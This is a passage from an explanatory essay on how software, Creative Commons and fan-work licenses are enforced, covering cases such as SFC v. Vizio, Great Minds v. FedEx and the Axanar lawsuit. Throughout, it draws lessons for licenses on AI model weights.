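Before any court reached that argument, Vizio moved the case to federal court in November 2021, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright license and not a contract, as LWN reported in *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts*. Federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that cover the same ground. If it preempted this claim, the Conservancy would be left with a copyright suit that it could not bring, because it was suing as a buyer and not as a copyright owner.

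Judge Josephine Staton sent the case back to state court on May 13, 2022. A contract claim survives copyright preemption if it has an "extra element" beyond the copying, adapting or distributing that copyright law already governs. Staton found one in the promise to supply source code. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying but gives nobody a right to receive code, and Staton wrote that such a right looked like "the very opposite" of the owner's exclusive rights.

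She drew on *Versata Software v. Ameriprise*, a 2014 Texas case. Versata had put a GPL program owned by a third company, XimpleWare, into its own software. Its customer Ameriprise did not own the GPL program, but accused Versata of breaking the promise to share source code. The Texas court allowed the claim because it concerned an additional obligation, not copying without permission.

Staton also described the source code duty as "best characterized as a covenant actionable only under breach of contract". Read literally, that would prevent programmers from suing for infringement over the duty, though their strongest remedies in the BusyBox suits and the German cases came from treating a GPL breach as infringement. But Staton was deciding only which court should hear a buyer's claim, and no copyright owner was a party to the case.

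### The state court's rulings of 2023 and 2024

The state judge was not bound by Staton's view, so Vizio argued preemption again when it asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. It noted that version 2 of the GPL allows distribution "provided that" the distributor supplies the source code. The appeals court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* had read the same two words as creating a condition. Vizio reasoned that if supplying the source code is a condition, failing to do so is infringement, and only a copyright owner can sue.

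Judge Sandy Leal refused the motion on December 29, 2023. She explained in the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023) that Jacobsen owned the copyright and that his contract claim rested on little more than a promise not to infringe it. The Conservancy, by contrast, was asking for source code, which copyright law does not provide as a remedy. On this reasoning, a missing source release could support an infringement claim by the copyright owner and a breach of contract claim by a buyer.

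Vizio warned that letting buyers sue would bring tens of thousands of lawsuits that no licensee would have expected. Leal answered, as in Marion's case, that copyright owners would bear the costs of enforcement "with no real benefit themselves", so buyers could count on getting source code "only if they have standing to enforce that right". She noted that the GPL has no language excluding suits by outsiders and that it requires a distributor who does not include the source code to offer it to "any third party". But she held only that a trial was needed to decide whether the Conservancy was a beneficiary.

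The Conservancy had filed its own motion on December 1, asking Leal to decide the point in its favor, according to its *Current Status of Vizio Case*. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024), issued in March, she struck out Vizio's preemption defense but left the beneficiary question open. The Free Software Foundation had said on its website that only a copyright holder or assignee could enforce the license, and Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy had said much the same in 2012. Leal had excluded one such statement as hearsay three months earlier, but Vizio now offered the statements as evidence of what an ordinary licensee would expect, and she found them enough to put the issue in dispute.

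The foundation has since taken the Conservancy's side. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, has said that users should be free to enforce their right to source code through any available legal mechanism.

Leal's second reason for refusing was that the Conservancy had not proved that Vizio left out the written offer of source code, which would have been enough to comply with the license.

### Reinstalling modified software: the ruling of December 23, 2025

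Version 2 of the GPL defines complete source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". The Conservancy had told Vizio in a written answer that the files should let a person of ordinary skill compile the software and install it on the same device with all its original features. Vizio asked the judge to rule that it had no duty to supply what a buyer would need to put modified software back on the television while keeping the set working properly. It cited version 3 of the GPL, which expressly requires installation information for some products, as evidence that version 2 does not.

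Leal agreed with Vizio. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she held that Vizio must provide the code in a form that others can obtain and revise "for use in other applications". She found nothing in version 2 that obliged the company to let people reinstall modified code on its televisions while keeping the sets working. She reasoned that the drafters could easily have written such a duty, and she would not imply one.

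The Conservancy responded the next day in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), denying that it had ever argued that the television must keep working. It wrote that someone who replaces Windows with Linux on a laptop does not expect Microsoft Word to keep running, and that a television owner should not expect Vizio's own applications to keep running either. It still maintained that buyers are owed the installation scripts. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, welcomed the ruling. In a post quoted by PPC Land, he interpreted version 2 as requiring the maker to publish the source but letting it control access to the device. He added that Vizio's original failure to publish the source "was obviously not ok".

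The Conservancy is right that the formal holding is narrow, since Leal ruled only on reinstallation that leaves the television working. But her reasoning is less favorable to the Conservancy, because if the scripts are meant to let people use the code in other applications, a buyer has a weak argument for scripts that reinstall it on the television. The Conservancy's own written answer about retaining all features also gave her grounds to treat the issue as a real dispute.

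### The February 2026 ruling and a trial that kept moving

Meanwhile the Conservancy had added a simpler theory. Vizio's televisions have a menu that offers source code on request, and the Conservancy's systems administrator, Paul Visscher, had asked for it. In its second motion, the Conservancy argued that this offer and request formed a direct contract, so it did not need to sue as a beneficiary. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy had never alleged such a contract and could not add one just before trial. In December 2025 Leal issued a tentative ruling for the Conservancy on the direct contract, according to *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*. She tentatively rejected the beneficiary argument, mainly on procedural grounds.

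Her final ruling, on February 17, 2026, left both theories for trial. As Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains, she found factual disputes about when the request was made and who made it, and conflicting evidence about the intent and scope of the GPL. The court has therefore not decided whether a buyer may sue. The firm also thinks the Conservancy may struggle to prove harm because its interest is in open source principles, not money, though the court could still order Vizio to hand over the code.

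The trial date has moved repeatedly. The court first set it for July 22, 2024, then moved it to later that year, as recorded in Gingerich's *Update Vizio trial date per today's hearing* (2024). An Orange County Superior Court order of August 2025 postponed the trial to October 6. The trial did not go ahead on its next date, January 12, 2026, because an older case needed more time, as Bradley Kühn (formerly spelled Kuhn) explained in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (2026). The last confirmed date was August 10, 2026.

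There was no public report of a trial or verdict by early December 2026. On December 4 the Conservancy's case page described the case as ongoing and gave the trial date as "late 2026", but it listed its last update as February 27, so it does not show whether the August trial went ahead. By early 2026 the docket had 710 entries, and Vizio's lawyers had questioned Gingerich under oath for ten hours. More than five years after filing, the Conservancy has no judgment on its main claim.

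### What buyer standing would mean for a model license

A win for the Conservancy would bind only Vizio, because a California trial court sets no precedent for other courts. Lawyers would still cite the reasoning, and some of it applies to open weights.

Downstream users of a model would gain little from the argument in Vizio. A television buyer has a claim because the GPL promises the buyer source code. A company that receives a fine-tuned model could copy the argument if the model's license required distributors to hand over something, such as training code. But a pass-through clause in a behavioral-use license mostly passes on prohibitions, and few recipients would sue a distributor for leaving those out. When an audience member asked Gingerich whether a buyer could sue over missing notices in permissively licensed software, he replied that the facts would be very different. He preferred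 to focus on cases where users lose the ability to modify what they own.

People harmed by a forbidden use have a better reason to sue but a harder legal case. Suppose someone uses a model to write abusive messages to a stranger, in breach of a license that forbids harassment. The stranger would have benefited had the user kept the promise, which meets the first part of the California test. The second part is doubtful, because the developer might have adopted the ban to protect its own reputation or limit its liability, with the safety of strangers as a by-product. The GPL is much clearer about whom it is meant to benefit, since its preamble says that recipients must be able to get the source code.

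Both arguments that Leal heard would come up again on the third part. The developer, like Mrs. Beman's estate, would pay for a lawsuit and gain nothing, which favors letting the victim sue. But a company that builds on a model could argue more forcefully than Vizio that it never expected to face every possible plaintiff in court, because Vizio knows how many televisions it has sold, while the company cannot know how many strangers might claim to have been harmed by the model. The victim would also have to show that the user had agreed to the license.

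A developer who wanted victims to have this right would need to state it in the license. Leal's refusal to read a reinstallation duty into version 2 shows the risk of relying on implication, and the Conservancy has had to argue for years about who may sue because the GPL does not specify it. A workable clause might make anyone targeted by a listed use an intended beneficiary of the list, with the right to enforce it against the user responsible. It should name a remedy, such as an order to stop or a fixed sum, because the victim's loss may be hard to value in money. The developer would also have to remove the standard contract term that denies rights to third parties, and avoid stating on its website that only the developer enforces the license.

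Such a clause would frighten corporate users, because people they had never heard of could sue them. A developer could reduce that risk by naming one nonprofit as the only outside enforcer. But most developers want wide adoption, so they have little reason to add even this narrower clause.

Standing would not solve the problem of detection either. In the opening example of an anonymous harasser, raising the chance of pursuit from 2% to 20% raises the expected cost of the breach from 50 cents to $5, still far below the $100 cost of complying. The Conservancy could buy a television and examine its software, but the target of an abusive message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

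## Noncommercial Creative Commons licenses in court

In the Vizio case, the Software Freedom Conservancy has had to argue that a buyer may sue at all. A photographer who releases a picture for noncommercial use owns the copyright and can therefore sue, but may have difficulty showing that a particular use was commercial. Creative Commons, a nonprofit founded in 2001, has offered a noncommercial option since its first licenses in December 2002. By 2009 it estimated that about two-thirds of its licenses on online works included that option. AI developers who forbid commercial use of their model weights rely on the same distinction between commercial and noncommercial use, which courts have tested mainly in cases about photographs and school worksheets.

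### An unclear edge

Version 2.0 of the license bars any use "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". Version 4.0, released in 2013, drops the word "private" but keeps the rest of the test. Neither version mentions the kind of user, so a company's use can be noncommercial and a charity's can be commercial. Version 2.0 expressly treats swapping files without payment as noncommercial. Creative Commons added that exception partly because a US court had ruled against the music service Napster, finding that trading songs online was commercial even though nobody paid.

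Most other cases require judgment. When a use has several purposes, "primarily" requires someone to decide which is the main one, as with a blog that its author writes for pleasure but that carries advertisements. "Commercial advantage" could cover a photograph on a company's website even if the page sells nothing. A school that charges pupils for printed copies may only be recovering its costs, and people disagree on whether those costs can include staff salaries. Creative Commons had collected almost 100 real cases of this kind, many from its own mailing lists, before it commissioned a study of what "noncommercial" meant to the public.

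### The 2009 study

The study appeared as *Defining "Noncommercial"* (Creative Commons, 2009). Netpop Research, a market research firm, began with interviews and with focus groups of more than 90 people. It then surveyed 1,000 American internet users who had created content such as photos or songs in the past year, and 1,005 who had used other people's content online. Respondents defined the terms in their own words. They also judged whether short scenarios were definitely commercial, definitely noncommercial or depended on the circumstances, and rated more detailed ones from 1 to 100.

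About 73% of creators and 76% of users defined a commercial use as one that makes money. More than three in four in each group called a use definitely commercial if the user earned money from it or from advertising beside it. More than six in ten said the same even when the advertising only covered the cost of hosting the website.

Respondents agreed much less on what is noncommercial. The most common example was use by an individual, including personal and private use, but only 19% of creators and 33% of users mentioned it. Respondents considered uses by charities and other organizations less commercial than moneymaking uses, but weren't sure they were noncommercial. Even so, more than 70% of each group thought the Creative Commons wording matched or was compatible with their own definition, and a similar share believed that other people defined the word as they did. An owner and a user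 who defined it differently could therefore accept the same license without noticing the difference.

Creators generally rated uses as less commercial than users did. If the creators were typical of people who choose noncommercial licenses, cautious users were giving up some uses that the owners would have allowed. The survey is limited evidence, because only 5% to 6% of those invited took part, all of them came from a panel that rewards volunteers, and a questionnaire rating doesn't show what an owner will do about a real use. Creative Commons also ran open polls among its followers around the world, who completed 3,337 questionnaires as creators and 437 as users. These followers were more tolerant of advertising, and they were split on whether Creative Commons should try to refine the clause.

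### Deutschlandradio and the photograph of a demonstration

The study came up five years later in a German court case. A photographer had posted a picture of a street demonstration on the photo-sharing site Flickr under version 2.0 of the noncommercial license. Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster that listeners fund through a broadcasting fee, used it on its website to illustrate an interview. It printed his name below the picture, with links to the original and the license. He sent a warning letter in January 2013. Deutschlandradio rejected his claim but replaced the picture, and he sued for an injunction, a €310 license fee and €507.50 in lawyer's fees.

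The Cologne trial court ruled for him in March 2014. It relied on a rule of German copyright law that tends to leave rights with the author, and concluded that "noncommercial" covered only purely private use. IRIS, a European newsletter on media law, objected that the license's own definition does not equate noncommercial with private.

The Cologne appeal court rejected the trial court's reading in *Urteil vom 31.10.2014* (OLG Köln, 2014). The judges reasoned that people use the license worldwide, so its meaning could not depend on special features of German law. They looked at the particular use, not the user's general line of work, so Deutschlandradio could not win simply because it was a public body without a profit motive. Its website was not strictly free either, because the broadcasting fee funded it.

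The judges then looked for a clear meaning and did not find one. A brochure published by Creative Commons described a picture on a private company's free website as clearly commercial, which suggested that the type of user mattered after all. Photographers might choose the noncommercial clause to help poor institutions or to keep selling to paying customers. Respondents in the 2009 study had rated use by government organizations at 65 to 75 on the scale where 100 meant definitely commercial. The example of noncommercial use they gave most often was private use, which matched the trial court's reading.

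The court decided the case under a German rule that resolves standard contract terms that remain unclear against the party that imposed them. The photographer counted as that party because he had made the license a condition for using his picture, even though he had not written it. Deutschlandradio could therefore use the picture as long as it gained no direct financial advantage from doing so.

The photographer still won his injunction, on a point that neither side had raised. The judges noticed that Deutschlandradio had cropped his name out of the bottom right corner of the picture. Crediting him below the picture was not enough, because the license also required users to keep existing notices. Deutschlandradio had also failed to say that the photograph was cropped. Under version 2.0, these breaches ended the license automatically, and the judges did not consider that unfair, since the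 user had paid nothing for very broad rights.

The photographer received €482.13 toward the cost of his lawyer's letter but no damages. German courts usually double the hypothetical license fee when a credit is missing. He offered this picture free for noncommercial use, and the court had classified Deutschlandradio's use as noncommercial, so the fee to be doubled was zero.

### Schools that paid a copy shop

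American courts had to decide whether a noncommercial license covers a business that a noncommercial user hires to copy the licensed material. Great Minds, a nonprofit, publishes a mathematics curriculum called Eureka Math. It sells the printed books and offers the material free under version 4.0 of a noncommercial Creative Commons license. In late 2015 and early 2016, it discovered that FedEx stores in Michigan and New York were charging school districts to copy the material. Great Minds told FedEx to pay a royalty or stop. FedEx refused, and Great Minds sued in March 2016.

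The two sides agreed on nearly everything else. FedEx accepted that its copying was commercial and would have broken the license if FedEx had been the licensee. Great Minds did not claim that the schools had done anything wrong. It argued that FedEx had become a licensee itself, because the license automatically offers the same terms to every "recipient" of the material.

In the Second Circuit's *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Servs., Inc.* (2018), Judge Susan Carney rejected the argument that a copy shop hired by a school district is a separate licensee. A school district can act only through people, and the teachers who copy worksheets act on its behalf. If everyone who handled the material were a separate licensee, each teacher would be one too, a result Carney would not accept without a clear statement in the license. She saw no difference between a school having its own staff make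 the copies and paying a shop to do it. The license did not mention hired help, and she did not think this omission made it ambiguous. Under ordinary agency law, a licensee may use outside help unless the license forbids it, so an owner who wants to prevent this has to say so in the license.

Great Minds also cited older cases in which copy shops had infringed copyright by producing course packs for students. Carney distinguished them partly because those shops had sold ready-made copies, while FedEx sold the service of copying. She also agreed with the trial judge that a licensee who sells copies of the material would clearly breach the license.

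Great Minds had meanwhile sued Office Depot in California. Office Depot had paid for a licensing agreement with Great Minds and ended it after the trial court ruled for FedEx, according to the case summary in Creative Commons' *Great Minds v Office Depot*. Great Minds argued that this case differed from the FedEx case because Office Depot had actively solicited the schools' business. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc* (2019). It held that the schools' use was within the license and that Office Depot did not become a licensee by making copies for them.

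The judges gave examples, reproduced in Education Week (2019), of the odd results the opposite rule would produce. Under that rule, a teacher could pay to use a copying machine in an Office Depot store but could not hand the pages to an employee to copy. A school could let its teachers make copies but could not pay a high school student to make them. The court refused a rehearing in February 2020.

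Creative Commons supported the copy shops' reading in both appeals, even though Great Minds was the one using the Creative Commons license. Neither court had to decide where commercial use begins, because nobody disputed that the copying was commercial and the schools' own purposes were noncommercial. Great Minds still suffered a substantial loss, because it used royalties to pay for new teaching materials and a customer that had been paying them stopped.

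### Lawsuits over a missing credit

After filing its brief in the FedEx case, Creative Commons (2017) wrote that disputes over the meaning of its licenses are rare. Photographers have sued much more often over missing or incorrect credit. Every Creative Commons license that requires credit lets the owner sue over these errors, which anyone who opens the web page can see.

*Rise of the Copyleft Trolls* (Stewart, 2022) describes how some photographers have made a business of enforcing Creative Commons licenses. They post pictures on Flickr or Wikimedia Commons under an older license, often one that allows commercial use, then search the web for copies or hire a service such as Pixsy to do so. If the credit is missing or incomplete, they demand perhaps $750, $1,500 or $3,500, and sue if the user does not pay. The claim can reach the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement, so a user who only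 made a mistake in the credit may find it cheaper to settle. Lawyers often take such cases for a share of the proceeds, which lowers the photographer's risk.

Stewart, a journalism professor with a law degree, identified 44 court opinions involving Creative Commons licenses and copyright claims. Larry Philpot, an Indiana photographer of musicians, was the plaintiff in 34 of them. According to court records, Philpot had filed 154 federal lawsuits since 2014, and Marco Verch, a German photographer, had filed 41 in 2019 and 2020 alone. An earlier count in The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog on academic publishing, covered about two dozen federal cases on these licenses from 2014 to 2018. These counts omit disputes in which the user pays after the first letter, since those never reach court.

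Goldman (2019), in *Photographer Sues for Failure to Provide Creative Commons-Required Attribution*, quoted a Texas court's remark that Philpot appeared to make money from photography mainly through settlements. Philpot testified that he had once earned $0.88 from a picture of Prince, taken at a concert that had cost him $2,000 to attend. In another case, *Texas Monthly*'s website had credited "Flickr/BehindTheMusic", Philpot's own account. He wanted a full caption with his name and web address, and he asked for $150,000 without first giving the magazine a chance to correct the credit.

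The sums that photographers actually obtained varied widely, as these cases from Stewart's study show.

| Defendant | Photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LifeZette, a news site | Elizabeth Warren, used 13 times | $139,000 judgment |
| WOS, a country music publisher | Two musicians | $40,000 settlement |
| Scene Entertainment | Macy Gray | $10,500, plus $13,754 in fees and costs; no defense filed |
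| Music Times | Norah Jones and John Mellencamp | $5,000 in total |
| LM Communications, a radio company | Willie Nelson | $3,500, plus $1,890 in costs |
| Media Research Center, an advocacy group | Kenny Chesney and Kid Rock | Nothing; the court found fair use |

LifeZette's conduct was much worse than an ordinary mistake. It removed the photographer's identifying information, named itself as the copyright owner and refused to take the pictures down. Philpot brought the other five cases, and the awards that judges set in them ranged from nothing to $10,500 before fees, far below what he had claimed.

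Defendants had some success with fair use, the US rule that allows certain copying without permission. One of its tests is whether the copying harms the market for the original, and several judges doubted that it could when the photographer offered the picture free to anyone who gave credit. Philpot replied that credit was valuable advertising. The appeals court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* had accepted a similar point about software notices, but Philpot had little evidence. He testified that only one person had ever contacted him after seeing his name beside a picture. Stewart also cites a stronger version of the argument by the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg. She argues that a photographer may give some pictures away to attract paying clients, in which case missing credits harm the whole business even if the free pictures have no price.

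Judges could also discourage these suits by refusing to award legal fees. Claria Horn Boom, a Kentucky judge, denied Philpot's fees against the radio company. An appeals court reversed her because he had technically won, but she denied them again, reasoning that an award would encourage more such suits. He had filed 15 in her district alone. PetaPixel's *Photographer Wins Copyright Lawsuit After Website Used His Creative Commons Image* (2024) reported that Philpot did win against Independent Journal Review, a news site that had used his picture of the musician Ted Nugent and linked to Nugent's Wikipedia page instead of crediting him.

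German courts gave photographers less reason to sue for money than American courts did. In August 2017 the Cologne trial court departed from the Deutschlandradio ruling and awarded damages for a free photograph that a website had used without naming the photographer. The appeal court again allowed none, according to the law firm LHR. The Hamm ruling on GPL software in June 2017 had also set the license fee at zero. The main difference is that American law offers statutory damages, which do not depend on a proven loss. That may help explain why a photographer from Cologne filed nine suits in American courts between February and April 2022. Internet & Technology Law's *Avoiding the Creative Commons Photography Trap* notes that each defendant had been free to use the picture commercially at no charge.

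### Creative Commons' answer to the lawsuits

Creative Commons changed its licenses before most of these suits. Under earlier versions, a user who breaks the terms needs the owner's consent to get the rights back. Version 4.0 restores them automatically if the user corrects the violation within 30 days of discovering it. GPL version 3 has a similar grace period. The change does not apply to pictures already published under older versions, and photographers can still choose an older version for new pictures. Stewart argues that high-volume litigants deliberately choose older versions.

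In August 2021, Creative Commons proposed enforcement principles because it had seen an "alarming increase in enforcement actions" over several years (*New License Enforcement Principles for Public Comment*, Creative Commons, 2021). The final version, published that December as the *Statement of Enforcement Principles*, borrows heavily from the principles that free software groups had adopted for the GPL. Like them, it makes compliance the main goal and lawsuits a last resort. Copyright owners may recover money under the principles but should not make enforcement a business model.

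According to the statement's explanations, an owner using an older license should restore the user's rights once the user has fixed the error, as version 4.0 would. Damages can reasonably equal the price of a separate license, or be higher for a repeat offender or someone who profited from the misuse. Creative Commons objects to owners who inflate their threats by counting statutory damages per copy instead of per work. It also wants a user who left out the credit to send the missing information, as far as possible, to people who already have the work.

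Creative Commons owns almost none of the works under its licenses, so it cannot hold photographers to these principles. The GPL principles likewise could not bind Patrick McHardy. Creative Commons suggested that platforms could write its principles into their own rules, which would give the principles some force.

### Noncommercial terms on model weights

A developer who releases weights for noncommercial use should expect courts to resolve gaps in the license against the developer. Under the Great Minds rulings, a university licensed to run such a model could probably pay a cloud company to run it, and the company's profit would not be a breach. A company that offers the model to any customer and charges for each request is in a weaker position because it looks more like a shop selling ready-made copies, though it could argue that each customer is the licensee and that it only supplies the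 machine. A developer can avoid this dispute by stating in the license whether others may host the model for payment. Carney told Great Minds that it could have drafted a similar term.

The meaning of "commercial" for models is at least as uncertain as it was for photographs. An employee may test a model at work without putting it in a product, a hospital that charges its patients may use one to sort their records, and a professor may use one in company-funded research. If the license left such a case unclear, a German court following the reasoning in the Deutschlandradio case would give the user the benefit of the doubt. A developer that wrote its own license would have even less excuse for ambiguity than a photographer who picked a standard one. Its published FAQ could also count as evidence of what the license means, as the Creative Commons brochure did in Cologne.

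A clear commercial breach is a more promising case for a developer that sells commercial licenses, as Entr'ouvert's case against Orange suggests. The developer still has to find the breach, and the photographers' record is a poor guide to how hard that is. A search service can match a picture on a public web page, where the missing credit is visible beside it. A company can run a noncommercial model on its own servers without publishing anything. Uploaders of fine-tuned models also sometimes drop the noncommercial label, so the next user never sees the restriction. The formula for the expected cost of a breach, with illustrative figures, shows how much the difficulty of detection matters.

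| | Website that omits a photo credit | Company that uses a noncommercial model internally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of pursuit | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of losing or settling | 90% | 60% |
| Loss | $1,500 | $150,000 |
| Expected cost of the breach | $864 | $2,250 |
| Cost of complying | $5 for adding the credit | $50,000 for a commercial license |

The website owner has good reason to add the credit. The company saves money by breaking the license, even though its possible loss is a hundred times larger than the owner's. It would still save money if detection were certain, because its expected cost would then be $45,000, less than the price of a commercial license. Buying the license would save money only if the possible loss were larger, for example because it included a claim on the company's profits, or if the license were cheaper. Developers who want companies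 to pay may therefore have more success if they price the license low enough that an ordinary legal department prefers to buy it.

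## Fan works and the rules rights holders set for them

Most people who write fan fiction, draw fan art or shoot fan films have no license to break, unlike a company that runs a noncommercial model for profit. They borrow someone else's characters and settings without asking, although US copyright law lets only the owner make or authorize such derivative works. A few could defend their work as fair use, and the rest depend on the owner not objecting. Some owners have published rules about which fan works they will leave alone, and these rules often restrict content as well as money. A developer that tries to control what strangers make from its model is doing something similar.

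### Why owners leave most fans alone

The law professor Tim Wu popularized the term "tolerated use" for infringement that an owner could stop but chooses to ignore. *Tolerated Use* (Wu, 2008) described an emerging "opt-in" system for copyright holders, in which copying continues until the owner gives notice that it objects. Wu also proposed a "no action policy", a public statement of the uses an owner will not pursue.

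In 2001, lawyers for Warner Bros., the studio behind the Harry Potter films, sent threatening letters to teenagers who ran fan sites. One of the teenagers, 16-year-old Heather Lawver, set up a site to fight back. The studio later came to tolerate fans. Slate's *Tolerated Use*, a popular version of Wu's argument, reported that such letters had mostly stopped, except to sites about the erotic side of Potter's world and large sites that sold unauthorized merchandise.

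Owners gain from this restraint. Fan works keep an audience interested between official releases and rarely compete with them, and suing a fan brings bad publicity, as Plagiarism Today's *Axanar Creator Faces New Legal Threat* (2023) explains. Some owners have still objected to fan works. The novelist Anne Rice had a reputation for threatening even noncommercial fan fiction writers, though she had become more tolerant by the early 2010s.

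An owner that tolerates fan works also gives up almost none of its legal rights. A fan who posts an erotic drawing of a protected character has copied and adapted the character, so the owner can sue for infringement even if it objects only to the eroticism. By contrast, bots that copied nothing did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. A developer that licenses its weights has given permission in advance, so it must show that the user lost that permission.

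### The *Axanar* lawsuit

Fans had been making Star Trek films for decades when Alec Peters, a longtime fan, released *Prelude to Axanar* in July 2014. The 21-minute film is about a war between the Federation and its enemies, the Klingons, and Peters had raised about $101,000 for it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. CBS, which owned the television series, and Paramount, which owned the films, did nothing. Peters then raised over $1.1 million for a full-length feature, which he advertised as a professional production. The two companies sued him for copyright infringement in December 2015.

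In January 2017, Judge Gary Klausner of the US District Court for the Central District of California decided most of the issues in *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Axanar Productions, Inc.* (2017). He found that the films were objectively similar to Star Trek, including in their costumes, spaceships and use of the Klingon language. He also held that copyright protected their hero, Garth of Izar, as a distinct character, even though Garth had appeared in only one television episode. Peters's new plot did not help his defense, because he had built it from so many protected elements.

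Klausner then rejected fair use on all four of the factors that US courts weigh:

- **Purpose of the use.** Peters wanted to add to Star Trek faithfully, so his films did not comment on it or change its meaning. Klausner also classed them as commercial, although Peters gave them away, because the free short had helped raise money for the feature and Peters hoped it would bring him other work.
- **Nature of the original.** Copyright protects published fiction strongly.
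- **Amount taken.** Star Trek elements ran through the whole production.
- **Effect on the market.** The studios might want to make such a prequel themselves, and Peters had asked fans to fund his film instead of paying for cable channels. Klausner thought free distribution might make the harm worse, since viewers may prefer a free film to a paid one.

Klausner's test for commercial use is stricter than the one in a Creative Commons noncommercial license, which depends on what a use is primarily intended for. Under his approach, giving away a fine-tuned model to attract donations or a job would count as commercial in a fair use analysis.

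Klausner left a jury to decide whether an ordinary viewer would find the works similar in overall feel and whether Peters had infringed willfully, which would have exposed him to the highest statutory damages. Peters said he had understood from CBS that it would tolerate noncommercial fan films, and many earlier ones had caused no dispute. He had also emailed CBS several times to report other people he suspected of using Star Trek without authorization, which Klausner thought a jury could see as respect for the studios' rights. An owner's years of tolerance can weaken its claim to the largest awards, because a violator can say he believed he had permission.

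The parties settled that month, before the trial. Peters could keep *Prelude* on YouTube without advertising and could make his feature as two 15-minute segments, according to World IP Review's *Paramount ends ‘Star Trek’ copyright battle with Axanar*. In the joint statement, which appears in TrekToday's *Axanar Lawsuit Settlement*, he acknowledged that both films had crossed boundaries acceptable to the studios.

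### Rules for everyone else

CBS and Paramount had published guidelines for all Star Trek fan films in June 2016, while the lawsuit was still going on. TrekToday reported that John Van Citters of CBS attributed the guidelines to abuses that had crept in with crowdfunding. The companies promise in *Fan Films* not to object to productions that follow ten rules. A film must run under 15 minutes, or under 30 in two parts, with no sequels. Its makers may raise at most $50,000, may not pay anyone and may not include people who have worked on official Star Trek productions. They may not earn money from sales or advertising. The content must be family friendly, which excludes nudity, drug use and hateful material.

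This is close to Wu's no action policy. The companies state that the guidelines are "not a license" and that they can withdraw them at any time. The published limits also make Peters's defense harder to repeat, because a filmmaker who exceeds them can hardly claim to have expected the companies to tolerate the film.

Fans feared that the rules would end their hobby. The fan blogger Jonathan Lane organized a protest group of more than a thousand people. It mailed 115 copies of a 38-page report to studio executives, but this changed nothing. Eight months later, he admitted in Fan Film Factor's *FAN FILM GUIDELINES* that the rules had hardly slowed fan film production. His late 2016 survey on the Axanar website shows which rules people followed.

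| Production | Changed to fit the rules | Did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Potemkin Pictures | Dropped its series names; films already ran 5 to 8 minutes | Possibly the ban on sequels, if characters returned |
| *Starship Antyllus* | Dropped "Star Trek" from its title | 35 minutes long; ninth episode of a series |
| *Aurora* | Dropped "Star Trek" from its title | 38 minutes in all |
| *The Federation Files* | Planned a new story and cast for each episode | First episode 47 minutes long |
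| *Star Trek Continues* | Nothing | 44 minutes long; four more episodes planned |

Changing a title is much easier than cutting a finished film by half. Several of the long films were already nearly complete when the rules appeared, so the survey gives little evidence of what their makers would have done if they had started from scratch. Of two other series, *New Voyages* stopped making episodes, and *Renegades* removed its references to Star Trek so that the rules no longer applied.

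James Kerwin, who wrote and directed for *Star Trek Continues*, noticed that the studios had promised not to sue people who followed the guidelines, without promising to sue everyone else. In another Fan Film Factor post, Lane compared ignoring the guidelines to returning to the uncertainty of 2015. Fans could now avoid that uncertainty by following ten rules, or accept it as before. One production, *Starship Republic*, asked CBS whether it could offer gifts to donors, which the rules forbid, and got a partial yes.

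### How the studios dealt with a repeat offender

Peters kept raising money after the settlement and, the studios alleged, drew a salary and sold Star Trek merchandise. The studios waited more than five years before starting arbitration in May 2022. In September 2023 the arbitrator found that Peters had broken the settlement and awarded the studios $292,372.54 in costs, the only money they sought. They then asked a Los Angeles court to confirm the award.

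Peters released the first of his two sequels, *The Gathering Storm*, on July 26, 2026. It ran 21 minutes, including four minutes of credits, and its cast included three actors with earlier Star Trek roles whom the settlement did not cover. After the premiere, Peters expected a takedown in less than about 36 hours, according to Fan Film Factor's *AXANAR* (2026). The studios had YouTube remove the film within three days, and Peters posted it on his own website.

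The film had drawn about 120,000 views on YouTube. Plagiarism Today's *Star Trek Fan Film Debuts, Quickly Removed* (2026) reported that the website had logged fewer than 2,000 views and downloads by early August. The comparison somewhat overstates the takedown's effect, because the keenest fans had already watched the film and Lane hosted a second copy on his blog. Even so, a single complaint to YouTube deprived Peters of most of the audience he could still have reached, whereas an arbitration award of nearly $300,000 had not stopped him from finishing the film. A supporter commenting on Lane's blog argued that the settlement required the studios to go to arbitration before seeking a takedown.

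### Doujinshi: a market that lives on restraint

Japan has a much larger tolerated trade in doujinshi, comics and books that amateurs publish themselves, many of them about characters from commercial manga, anime and games. Their main market is Comic Market, a volunteer-run fair in Tokyo. It began in December 1975 with 32 groups of sellers and about 700 visitors. In December 2019, about 750,000 people attended over four days, and tens of thousands of groups sold their work.

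The sellers charge for their books, which would break the Star Trek rules, but most print small runs and hope to cover their costs. Publishers have reasons to accept this. Some find new artists among the sellers, and many professionals started there or still take part. The organizers inspect a sample of each new book on the day, mainly for breaches of Japan's obscenity law rather than for copyright infringement.

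Rights holders have intervened in a few cases that fans still remember. In January 1999, after Nintendo complained, Kyoto police arrested a woman in Fukuoka who had drawn and sold an erotic Pokémon comic. A court fined her ¥100,000, under $1,000 at the time. The arrest shocked fans because erotic parodies of other series were common. Its lesson was specific to Nintendo, which was protecting a franchise for children.

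The dispute over *Doraemon* concerned a fan work that was too successful. Fujiko F. Fujio, who created the children's manga about a robot cat, died in 1996 without writing an ending. In 2005 an amateur artist, Yasue T. Tajima, published an ending in which the boy Nobita grows up to become an engineer and repairs the robot cat. The drawings matched the original so closely that some readers thought the ending was official. It sold about 13,000 copies, far more than an ordinary doujinshi. The publisher Shogakukan and Fujiko's company objected, and in 2007 Tajima apologized, handed over part of the proceeds and destroyed the remaining copies.

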